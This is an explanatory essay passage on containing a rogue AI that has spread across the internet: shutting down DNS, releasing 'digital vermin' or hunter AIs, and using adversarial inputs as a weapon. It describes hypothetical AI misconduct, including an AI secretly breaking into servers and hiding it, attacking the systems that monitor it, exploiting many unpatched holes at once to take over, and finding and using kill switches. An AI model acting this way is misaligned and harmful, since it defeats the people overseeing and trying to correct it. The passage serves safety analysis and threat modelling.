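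The second option was to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to do part of this through the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run the central ones are based there. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Other methods would require controlling network companies around the world or disconnecting a huge number of cables. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt it down without using the internet.

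The third option was to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres while its target had to find computers wherever it could, which might give the hunter a decisive advantage. But an AI independent enough to win might also be impossible for people to control. Vermeer thought this option more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative.

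He concluded that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has already spread across the world, which makes prevention very important, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he said would probably be better wherever people could identify the target.

An attack on cognition could be used alongside such measures. If hostile text halted most copies for an hour, people might use that time to seize the machines. They would have to send the text before shutting down the internet, because the shutdown would block its delivery.

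### A weapon worth keeping?

People can't easily make helpful AI systems robust while leaving hostile ones vulnerable. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean posted the FAR.AI essay on the forum LessWrong, where one reader commented that adversarial examples are "a weapon against the AIs we can use for good", and that solving the problem would let AI systems harden themselves.

The reader was thinking mainly of interrogation. An AI that had secretly broken into a server might have trouble hiding it from people who were good at jailbreaking it. The reader also raised a "clownier" idea, which was to confuse robot armies with camouflage that worked as an adversarial example. The best arrangement might be to train AI systems to resist nearly everything except a few secret inputs. But the reader noted that these exploits would matter most once AI systems could retrain themselves without permission, and by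 then they might have fixed the weaknesses.

One of the essay's authors agreed that weaknesses in the main system could be useful and suggested that cryptography might help to hide them. But the author expected advanced systems to eventually improve themselves until they are robust, if robustness is achievable at all. The period in which an AI is dangerous enough to need testing with adversarial examples, but not yet able to resist them, "might be quite short". The tests could still give an early warning.

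The two disagreed less than the word "weapon" suggests, since the reader guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm overall. Neither proposed defeating a superintelligence with a clever input. Using the same weakness to catch a deceptive model while its developer still controls it is more modest and more realistic, because the model only has to give itself away sometimes and there are no escaped copies to worry about.

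The case for keeping the weakness also has to account for others who could exploit it, including criminals, spies and a hostile AI. The AI could attack the systems that people use to monitor it, and would probably be better at this than people are at attacking the AI. Another commenter on the essay argued that the danger could build up unnoticed, because companies tend to fix a security hole only when somebody is likely to find it worth exploiting. Holes that are too difficult or unprofitable for today's attackers therefore stay open. A more capable AI could then exploit many of them at once, which might let it take over when it would otherwise have been too weak.

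A secret weakness known only to its makers would avoid some of this, but an adversary might discover it. Vermeer considered building a kill switch into the digital vermin so that people could remove them after the crisis. He treated the switch as desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it to wipe the vermin out. A developer who planted an off-switch in its own models would be taking the same risk.

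The argument for fixing the weakness seems stronger. The benefits of robust helpers and robust public services are fairly certain, whereas the weakness is useful as a weapon only if an attack meets all five conditions. The strongest exception covers only models being tested on a developer's isolated machines, where an exploitable flaw helps the testers and few other people can reach it.

### If every system can exploit every other

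The FAR.AI essay also considers what would happen if nobody ever solved robustness, and even superintelligent systems could exploit one another. It calls this situation volatile and describes several possible outcomes. The systems might attack one another constantly, or hold back for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers do. Or they might agree not to attack, and perhaps even alter themselves so that they provably couldn't, although each would have trouble checking that the others had done so.

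The essay describes deterrence as unstable here. A country can usually tell who launched a missile, but it is much harder to tell who wrote a hostile input. Many more people and systems could also write one, whereas only a few countries have nuclear weapons. A single AI might instead gain such a lead that the others could no longer threaten it, which would end the fighting but concentrate a great deal of power in one place.

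Attacks on cognition would have the best chance of stopping a superintelligence in this future, because the flaws would never go away and capable attackers would always be looking for them. But the most capable attackers would be other AI systems. People might survive by having one of these systems on their side, but they would then depend on it staying there and being harder to exploit than its rivals.
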